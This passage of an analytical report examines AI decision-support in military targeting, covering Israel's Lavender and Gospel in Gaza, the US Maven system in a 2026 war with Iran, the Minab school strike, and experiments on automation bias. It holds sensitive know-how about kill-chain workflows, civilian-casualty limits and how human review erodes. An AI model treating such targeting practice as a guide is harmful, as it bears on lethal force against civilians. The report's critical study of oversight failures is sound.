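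If the 90 percent accuracy figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its peak did not belong there. If that figure came from a sample of 400 people, for example, the true number could be from about 2,600 to 4,800. Because 3,700 is only about one in 600 of the people in Gaza who did not belong on the list, a program that rarely mislabels civilians can still put thousands of them on a target list.

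Checking that each target was a man would have caught few of these errors. B. said most arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. The error rate probably also rose when the army ran short of targets. Officers then lowered the score needed to mark someone, and at times the list included police and civil defence workers.

The witnesses disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which is about when the army reportedly approved the list. Another said the full list came into use a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

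### The army's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It also gave a very different account of the checks.

| | Anonymous officers | IDF statements |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender provides | A score from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza | Cross-referenced intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
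| How staff confirm a junior target | They check that the person is a man | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves |
| How they weigh civilian deaths | A fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |
| How much discretion people have | They treat the software's output almost as an order | An operational commander makes the final decision |

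The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, in which a serving officer described such a tool. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," though he also stressed that people make the final decisions. He spoke before the war, so the presentation is good evidence that the tool existed, but not of how officers later reviewed its output.

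The two accounts of the checks may both be true, since the army describes what its regulations require and the officers describe what they did. If so, commanders let staff ignore a regulation that was still in force, a clear example of an eroded check. Time pressure played some part, as B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." But this was induced pressure, because most of the junior militants were at home when the army bombed them, and waiting an hour to check a name would seldom have put Israeli soldiers in danger.

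Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli army doesn't seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that Israel has used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. It adds that nobody can fully test the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

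Outsiders know even less about Gospel. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is about 320 a day. The army said that AI had selected many of the targets and that Gospel was reducing civilian casualties, but it hasn't said how many targets Gospel suggested or how many of its suggestions analysts rejected. Human Rights Watch could not document when the army used these tools or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

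### How Maven handles a target

The US military's Maven Smart System helps with more of the kill chain than Gospel or Lavender because it also helps plan the attack. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work. Maven replaces them, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of his remarks.

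Maven puts its data feeds on a single map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and the system ranks them by importance. It then proposes which unit should attack, with what weapons and from what direction. The user picks a plan by clicking on it. US officials say a person always makes the final decision to strike, but they haven't said publicly how long that person usually takes.

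Language models have added written analysis. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who helped write its AI policy. Allen said that in about 2019, software could identify 20 people in a drone photo. Current models, he said, can add that none of them were there yesterday, that they have weapons nearby, and which aircraft are in range, and can "almost write the first draft" of an intelligence report.

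A good AI draft saves the analyst time, but it also shapes what he looks at first, which could weaken his review. Air Force Times reports that Maven's language model drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gives no source. If this is true, military lawyers may be reading an argument for a strike before they have formed their own view.

Public test results for Maven are old. The Army exercise in which 20 people did the work of 2,000 took place several years ago, and the Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites come from a 2024 news report. There, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran.

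In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right only about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 percent. A general said it had been trained on the wrong data. Newer software may be much better calibrated, but a reviewer can't tell whether it is from a high confidence score alone.

### The pace in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and close to 2,000 in about four days, as Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reported from US Central Command's statements. By 6 April, CENTCOM had counted more than 13,000. Its running totals give these approximate rates:

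| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 13 | 4,000 | 440 |
| Days 14 to 38 | 7,000 | 280 |

The average over the whole period was about 340 targets a day, close to Israel's early pace in Gaza, though the two militaries may count them differently.

Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military "deploy over 2,000 munitions" against as many separate targets in four days. Task & Purpose confirmed that the document is authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. A sworn declaration is stronger evidence than a press briefing, but helping to "deploy" munitions could mean anything from finding the targets to assigning aircraft to them.

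Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the best-known official statement about speed in a video on 11 March. He said AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours and sometimes days. DefenseScoop also quotes him as promising, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper did not name the tools, and his only example was sifting through large amounts of data. His claim is therefore about how fast staff could prepare a decision, not how long anyone spent making it.

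### Targets prepared before the war

No official has published how many of the targets came from lists that planners drew up before the war, but the evidence suggests that most of the first day's targets did.

The long planning that General Caine described was "against this particular target set", according to the U.S. Department of War. A senior Israeli officer spoke of "many weeks" of joint planning with the United States, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank focused on US-Israeli security ties. Defense One (2026) lists headquarters, missile sites, air defences and command centres among the initial targets. Many of these are buildings or bases that analysts could have studied for years, but the list also includes Iranian ships and submarines, whose positions would have needed updating.

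*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the preparation, based on interviews with former military officials, most of them unnamed. Central Command has compiled its list of targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can have image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures. The officials said the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on file.

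If they are right, the thousand strikes on the first day are weak evidence that officers rushed to approve AI recommendations. Software may have helped schedule the attacks and match weapons to targets whose review had begun long before. But a review can go out of date, as the strike on a school in Minab showed.

We could learn more about fast approval from the later weeks. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) reports that aircraft carried out 200 dynamic strikes in a single night at the end of March. In these strikes, crews already in the air received new targets, such as a launcher that had just appeared. If that night was otherwise typical of the period, about 70 percent of its targets were dynamic. Staff had the least time for these targets and probably relied most on AI for them, yet the military has published almost nothing about how it reviewed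 them.

According to unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) repeats the claim. In Gaza, B. said, his unit ran through its targets quickly, so it lowered the threshold for new ones. There is no public evidence that US forces did the same. Still, a military that strikes faster will run out of good targets sooner, and it may then feel pressure to accept worse ones.

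### Fewer reviewers and faster adoption

In early 2025, a month after taking charge of the Pentagon, Hegseth fired the top judge advocates general, who lead the military's lawyers. He has called military lawyers "roadblocks", according to the news organisation ProPublica. Other lawyers kept advising commanders, and there are no public figures for how many reviewed targets in Iran. But a lawyer who has seen his most senior colleagues lose their jobs may hesitate to object to a strike.

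The Pentagon also dismantled most of a programme to reduce civilian harm, which had employed about 200 people. Former staff told ProPublica that around 90 percent of it had gone. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, although the command later refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. Air Force Times dates these cuts to February 2026, but ProPublica reports that the programme was already collapsing a year earlier. ProPublica's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

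The job of these advisers was to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list, ideally months before a war. They also looked into reports of civilian deaths so that commanders could learn from mistakes. They could not veto a strike. Critics argued that the law of war already protects civilians and that extra oversight might make commanders hesitate. Oversight may cause hesitation when the target is a launcher about to move, but that is a weak objection to updating a list of schools and hospitals before the fighting starts.

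Current and former officials, nearly all anonymous, also told ProPublica that the administration had allowed people at a lower level to authorise lethal force and had widened the categories of permissible targets. Neither change requires AI. Together with the staff cuts, they could have weakened review in Iran even without Maven.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pressing the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven a programme of record and pushed every service to adopt it by September, Air Force Times reports. At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Hegseth said AI gives the military an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. Earlier that month, President Trump had told *Time* magazine that he would not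 allow AI to make lethal decisions.

With more targets and fewer reviewers, each review gets less time. The published accounts of these orders mention a deadline for adopting the software but no minimum time for reviewing a target.

### A formality or better information

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people rely more on the machine, the Arms Control Association reports. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. He also worries that one design flaw could cause errors across many targets, because the software does so much of the combining of intelligence. Their reasoning is plausible, but neither gives a measured review time from Iran. The accounts of the officers in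 Gaza are better evidence that approval can become a formality, though these officers are few and anonymous.

Defenders of the systems say they can use information that people used to miss. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left much of their intelligence unused because they had too few analysts. Software that processes the rest could show that a target is a mistake as easily as it could find a new one. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, thinks the important question is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. Critics could accept that distinction and still argue that an officer with no practical way to spot an error has little control.

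In Iran, AI cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, cites this as a way AI made crews safer. This use of AI didn't obviously weaken the review of strikes, because a faster warning about an enemy missile doesn't take time away from the person deciding what to bomb.

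The claim that AI makes strikes more precise is harder to assess, because software that identifies the right person may do little to protect people nearby. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the person marked and five civilians nearby. If the software mistakenly marks civilians in 10 of the strikes, 510 civilians die, and perfect identification would reduce that number only to 500.

In Gaza, the army's limit on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. B. said the limit for junior targets fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. Three of the officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save expensive ones. US intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45 percent of Israel's air-dropped munitions were unguided, while the IDF has said that a clear majority were precision-guided. The army could have made these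 choices about policy and cost with or without AI.

Feldstein also doubts that striking faster helps to win wars. He thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with military success. In late November 2026, nine months after the war began, Iran was continuing to attack US forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz. This weakens the argument that the military had to hurry, because striking so many targets so quickly achieved less than its leaders had hoped, though it doesn't show that any particular strike lacked proper review.

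### The missing records

Software that sends targets to an officer's screen can easily record when he opens a file, what he looks at and when he approves it. For a prepared target, the log would also need to cover the earlier reviews, because the last check may be only a brief confirmation.

The rejection rate would be especially useful alongside a measured error rate. If 10 percent of Lavender's names were wrong, reviewers who made no mistakes would have rejected 10 percent. If the log showed that they rejected only 1 percent, they would have missed at least nine out of ten errors. Israel reportedly measured the error rate, so the rejection rate is the main missing number.

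Logs would still not show what would have happened without AI. In Gaza, the army expanded its use of Lavender and its definition of a target at about the same time, so comparing the war with earlier ones can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the broader definition.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after US forces introduced an early version of Maven there in December 2017. It finds that harm increased and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. But the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, which alone could have raised the toll. The number of US strikes that used Maven is still classified, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not.

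Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Without Maven, the commander might never have known about the vehicle, so the software did more than speed up a decision.

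## The Minab school strike as a test case

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. Leaks from the US military's investigation let outsiders learn in unusual detail how the target got onto the strike list.

### From naval base to school

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that the Iranians fenced the building off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances between 2013 and 2016. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Guard kept using the base, less than 100 yards away, according to Air Force Times.

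The school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those ties did not make it a lawful target, because children are civilians whatever their parents do. Information about the school was public. It had a website, and within a week of the strike Human Rights Watch (2026) had reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images going back 25 years.

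### A note in the wrong system

A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

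The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, therefore still listed the school as part of the base when Central Command prepared its strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the target coordinates.

Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had been separate for at least three years, and its painted walls and football pitch were visible in commercial images from 2018. If the date is right, reviewers either did not look closely at the imagery or trusted the label more than what they saw.

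Nobody has established publicly whether Central Command asked for vetting, the optional recheck by outside agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Either commanders gave up a check that might have caught the error, or the outside agencies missed the school even though it had its own website.

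Three sources told CNN that senior officers also received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The officers approved the targets anyway.

### The missiles and the dead

Three missiles hit the school compound between about 10 and 10.45 a.m. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security identifies the weapons as Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. It is unclear whether anyone in the US chain of command checked the result of the first strike before the others landed, or whether the military had programmed all three in advance.

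Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 182:

- Iranian officials gave a figure of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to CNN's Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to her colleague Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
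- Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March.
- A Russian newspaper's summary of a Bloomberg report, Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026), gives more than 150, including 123 children.

Most of these numbers probably come from Iranian authorities, who did not give UN investigators the access they requested. The best independent check comes from the monitoring group Airwars, which spent months documenting the names and ages of the dead. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

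### The inquiry

KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported that President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible. But within a week the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion and attributed the strike to a targeting mistake.

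The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen's sources said in July that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced that stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

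That explanation is plausible, since the causes were old, but it doesn't explain why the DIA couldn't have run its review alongside the inquiry. One source thought the Pentagon was trying to limit the damage. A year earlier, a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's witnesses had said. Other commanders who were still bombing Iran might have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

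On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper requesting the full investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all by 20 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Two months after that deadline, the Pentagon told CNN that the investigation was still under way.

Bloomberg reported on 19 September that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian outlets repeated the report without independently confirming it. One of the fuller retellings is *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. US officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws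 in it.

Two days before the Bloomberg report, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The State Department told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible. In *UN Report*, the antiwar writer Anzalone (2026) says the mission found that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school, but the passage he quotes names the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which is different from knowingly attacking children. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. This fits the leaks, since the missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at, and the mistake was about what the building was.

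### Was it simply an old mistake?

One explanation is that the strike resulted from an error people made years ago and never corrected, and had little to do with the pace of the war. Albergotti reported that the compound was probably a deliberate target from Central Command's long-standing list. A lawyer reviewing a file with the wrong label would have found nothing to object to, however long the review took.

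The history of the file supports this view. An analyst had enough time to notice the school in 2019, and did. The failure was in passing the information on, and an ordinary link between two databases might have prevented it. Similar mistakes happened long before Maven. In the Belgrade embassy bombing, for example, US planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

The repeated reviews more likely shared a weakness, such as reliance on the same database entry, than missed the error independently. If there were five reviews after 2019, each with an independent 50 percent chance of catching the error, all five would miss it only about 3 percent of the time. If they did share a weakness, a sixth review of the same kind would probably have failed too.

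Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, blames the long decline of targeting as a career. He told the Los Angeles Times that this happened while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams may have made this worse, since those teams had also helped confirm that targets were military sites, according to Michigan Public (2026).

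This explanation accounts for the error in the file but not for the decision to use the file after a warning. It may also be wrong that the preparation was leisurely. Planners added hundreds of locations to their lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. The base could have been on file for decades while the school building became a separate target only that February.

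The file's edit history would largely settle whether haste caused the strike. If someone chose the building as a target years ago, and a reviewer with enough time and a current image approved it again in 2026, then haste was not the cause.

### Did the rush to start the war remove the last check?

CNN's reporting on the warnings is the best evidence that speed mattered. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts could not update everything before the attack, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

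If this is right, the check eroded in the sense used earlier, because the commanders had been told that the files needed another look and went ahead without one. The time pressure was also induced, since the school was not going to move and the United States chose the day the war began. Without delaying the war, commanders could have started with targets whose files were current and left the others for later in the week.

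The time saved by skipping re-vetting depends on what re-vetting involved. Suppose all of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets carried a warning. If comparing a new satellite image of each site with its file took 20 minutes, a team of 20 analysts working eight-hour days would have finished in about two days. If a full recheck took four hours per target, the same team would have needed 25 days. The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so the quick comparison was almost certainly feasible, and the full recheck might have been with extra staff.

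This also matters legally, because the duty to verify targets extends only to what is feasible. Just Security doubted that using years-old data on a fixed, easily observed site met that standard. CNN later reported the warnings, which weaken the commanders' position. But a warning that many files were old is less specific than a warning that one building was a school.

The case calls for caution because the claim about expediency comes from two anonymous people, and commanders may have received so many warnings about old data that the warnings no longer meant much to them. More time would also have helped only if analysts had used it to look at new images rather than reread the same entry.

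Comparing how Central Command handled the flagged targets could show how much the rush mattered. If it rechecked some of them and removed those that had become civilian sites, but ran out of time before it reached the school, the rush caused the deaths there. If it rechecked the school and approved it as a target anyway, something other than the rush was responsible.

### Could AI have caught the error?

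Albergotti argues that closer AI analysis of satellite images or a simple internet search might have prevented the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag odd cases for a person to review.

A tool like this would not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and that the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. Analysts would then have to check about 59 sites. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 20 hours, which staff could manage even in the last days before a war.

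Central Command already had Maven, and the school still stayed on the target list. An image comparison can't help with a building that nobody suspects if reviewers request one only when something seems odd. To catch such errors, the software would have to compare images for every target by default.

The September report also suggests that Maven may have made some staff less careful, if they assumed it would flag stale data when nobody had built it to do so. Just Security warns that a tool that takes in old labels can pass them on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Officials said in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. That can be true even if people relied on AI to catch such errors. None of the published accounts shows that AI chose the school as a target.

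Commanders who set aside a warning that their data were old might also have set aside an AI warning from Maven. But a message that a building appears to be a girls' school is much harder to ignore than a message that a file is out of date.

This explanation is the easiest of the three to test. Engineers could give the software only the data that existed on 27 February, run it on the whole first-day target list, and count the civilian sites it found and the false alarms it raised. Testing it on the school alone would prove little, because everyone now knows what to look for. Maven's logs should record whether anyone requested an image comparison before the strike.

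### What one case can show about time pressure

The three explanations mostly concern different stages, so more than one can be true. On the present evidence, bad record-keeping put the school on the target list, and the rush to open the campaign probably removed the last good chance to take it off. The record-keeping failure is fairly well established, since several outlets reported it and satellite images support it, but the claim about the rush depends on CNN's sources. AI could plausibly have caught the error, but this is untested.

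The Minab strike killed more than 100 children even though analysts had years to correct the target file, so long preparation doesn't guarantee that a target is safe to strike. The case also shows that time pressure can affect even a target that isn't urgent, if commanders treat the start of a campaign as a deadline for every file.

One strike can't show how often haste leads to such mistakes. The public knows about this file because the strike was a disaster, but has heard almost nothing about the other old files commanders approved that week. If hundreds carried the same warning and nearly all were still accurate, bypassing it was a risk that seldom led to a mistake. Minab was only the most visible result if many of them were wrong. An audit of a random sample of first-day targets, with and without warnings, would tell us more than further leaks about the school.

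The Minab strike also provides little evidence about decisions in which waiting has a real downside, such as whether to strike a rocket launcher that is about to move.

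## Experiments and wargames on decisions under time pressure

Experimenters can study the effect of time pressure on a small scale by planting errors in a machine's advice, setting a time limit and counting how many errors people catch. They can't rerun a real event, such as the first day of the war with Iran, and give the reviewers twice as long.

Most of these studies look for automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong output, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which they reject correct output. Either can be deadly. The Patriot crews who helped shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted their system too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under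 extreme stress, rejected its output.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from nine countries who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features (the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail) to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants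 could keep their first answer or change it.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
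| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best measure of automation bias because it covers only the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. Its estimates also adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The margins of error in the last row do not overlap, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the cadets were harder to mislead on this task.

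The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, which complicates the comparison. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, especially from a source described in the instructions as extensively tested. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore have been a sensible choice.

The comparison of algorithm aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, about 45 percent, and that both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. But these figures seem to include cases in which the AI agreed with the participant. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, about 44 percent of them with AI advice, and half of those would have been easier rounds. That makes about 519 easier rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table.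 So a cadet who answered "enemy", was advised "enemy" and kept that answer was apparently counted as rejecting correct advice.

A rough correction assumes that the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice. In those 258 rounds, the AI would have agreed with the cadets about 199 times and disagreed about 59 times. Cadets would then have rejected good advice in about 30 of the 59, or roughly half. If the time limit cut their accuracy to 70 percent, the rejection rate would be over 60 percent. The cadets probably rejected a good deal of correct advice, but the published totals can't show whether they did so more or less often than civilians.

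Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made the cadets better judges of AI advice, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also volunteered for a little course credit, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but in the regression analysis a person's background in AI had no detectable effect on how often wrong advice misled them.

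Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person made little difference. Neither distinction had much effect on the matched civilians. The testing label was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random, though it is generally reasonable to listen more to a tested adviser.

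Because the advice was random, the experiment also differed from real use. A military would not buy a system that was no better than chance, and officers who work with an accurate one for months may stop checking it. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiment may therefore understate how often officers would follow a rare mistake by a system they had learned to trust.

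### The nine-country experiment

The aircraft test comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave it to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They thought complete novices would be wary and people with a lot of experience would know its limits. The results fit this pattern. The chance that someone switched their answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and they measure reliance on advice in general, since the count includes people who switched to the right answer.

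Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults could stand in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform differently. The West Point results are evidence against that assumption. If cadets are so much harder to mislead than civilians of the same age, surveys of the public may not reliably predict how soldiers behave.

The experiment also provides little evidence about time pressure. The harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about three percentage points, but they combined shorter time limits with pictures that hid more of the plane, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the shorter limits. The limits also applied to identifying the aircraft, whereas commanders are usually short of time to check the machine's answer.

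### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to a real targeting decision. The researchers built a replica of a military's AI decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

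Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software. More detailed information closed the gap. According to a reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier's post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of source data for each strike.

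This study is the strongest evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI. The sample is large, the participants serve in a military that uses such systems, and the task was to approve or refuse a strike. However, the abstract does not report the size of the effect, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

An officer can also distrust the software without getting better at catching its errors. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and a wary officer refuses 40 roughly at random. He approves 60, including about six wrong ones. Fewer civilians die because there are fewer strikes, but about one in ten approved targets is still a mistake. To find out whether wariness improves review, researchers would have to compare how often people refuse wrong targets with how often they refuse right ones.

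The same question applies to explanations. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. That is encouraging if people approved more good recommendations and fewer bad ones, but if they approved more of both, the explanations mainly made the software more persuasive. Talbert's worry about framing also applies, because the software may select the three pieces of source data that support its conclusion.

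Aversion to AI tools does more harm as the tools improve. In a US Air Force experiment described by Breaking Defense (2026), the best of several AI tools drew up tactical courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The scenario was complex and unlike those Air Force training usually covers, so the professionals may have been at a disadvantage. Still, a planner who rejected that tool's plans out of habit would often have replaced them with worse ones.

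### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed the attitudes of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most aged 36 to 55 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The US military draws its future generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a scenario at once to see how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a range from zero to one.

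| Change in the scenario | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI far more than any other factor. Officers also trusted AI less when it operated without human control, particularly for strikes, and slightly more when it collected intelligence. When Lushenko repeated a scenario to check for careless answers, officers gave the same rating 87 percent of the time.

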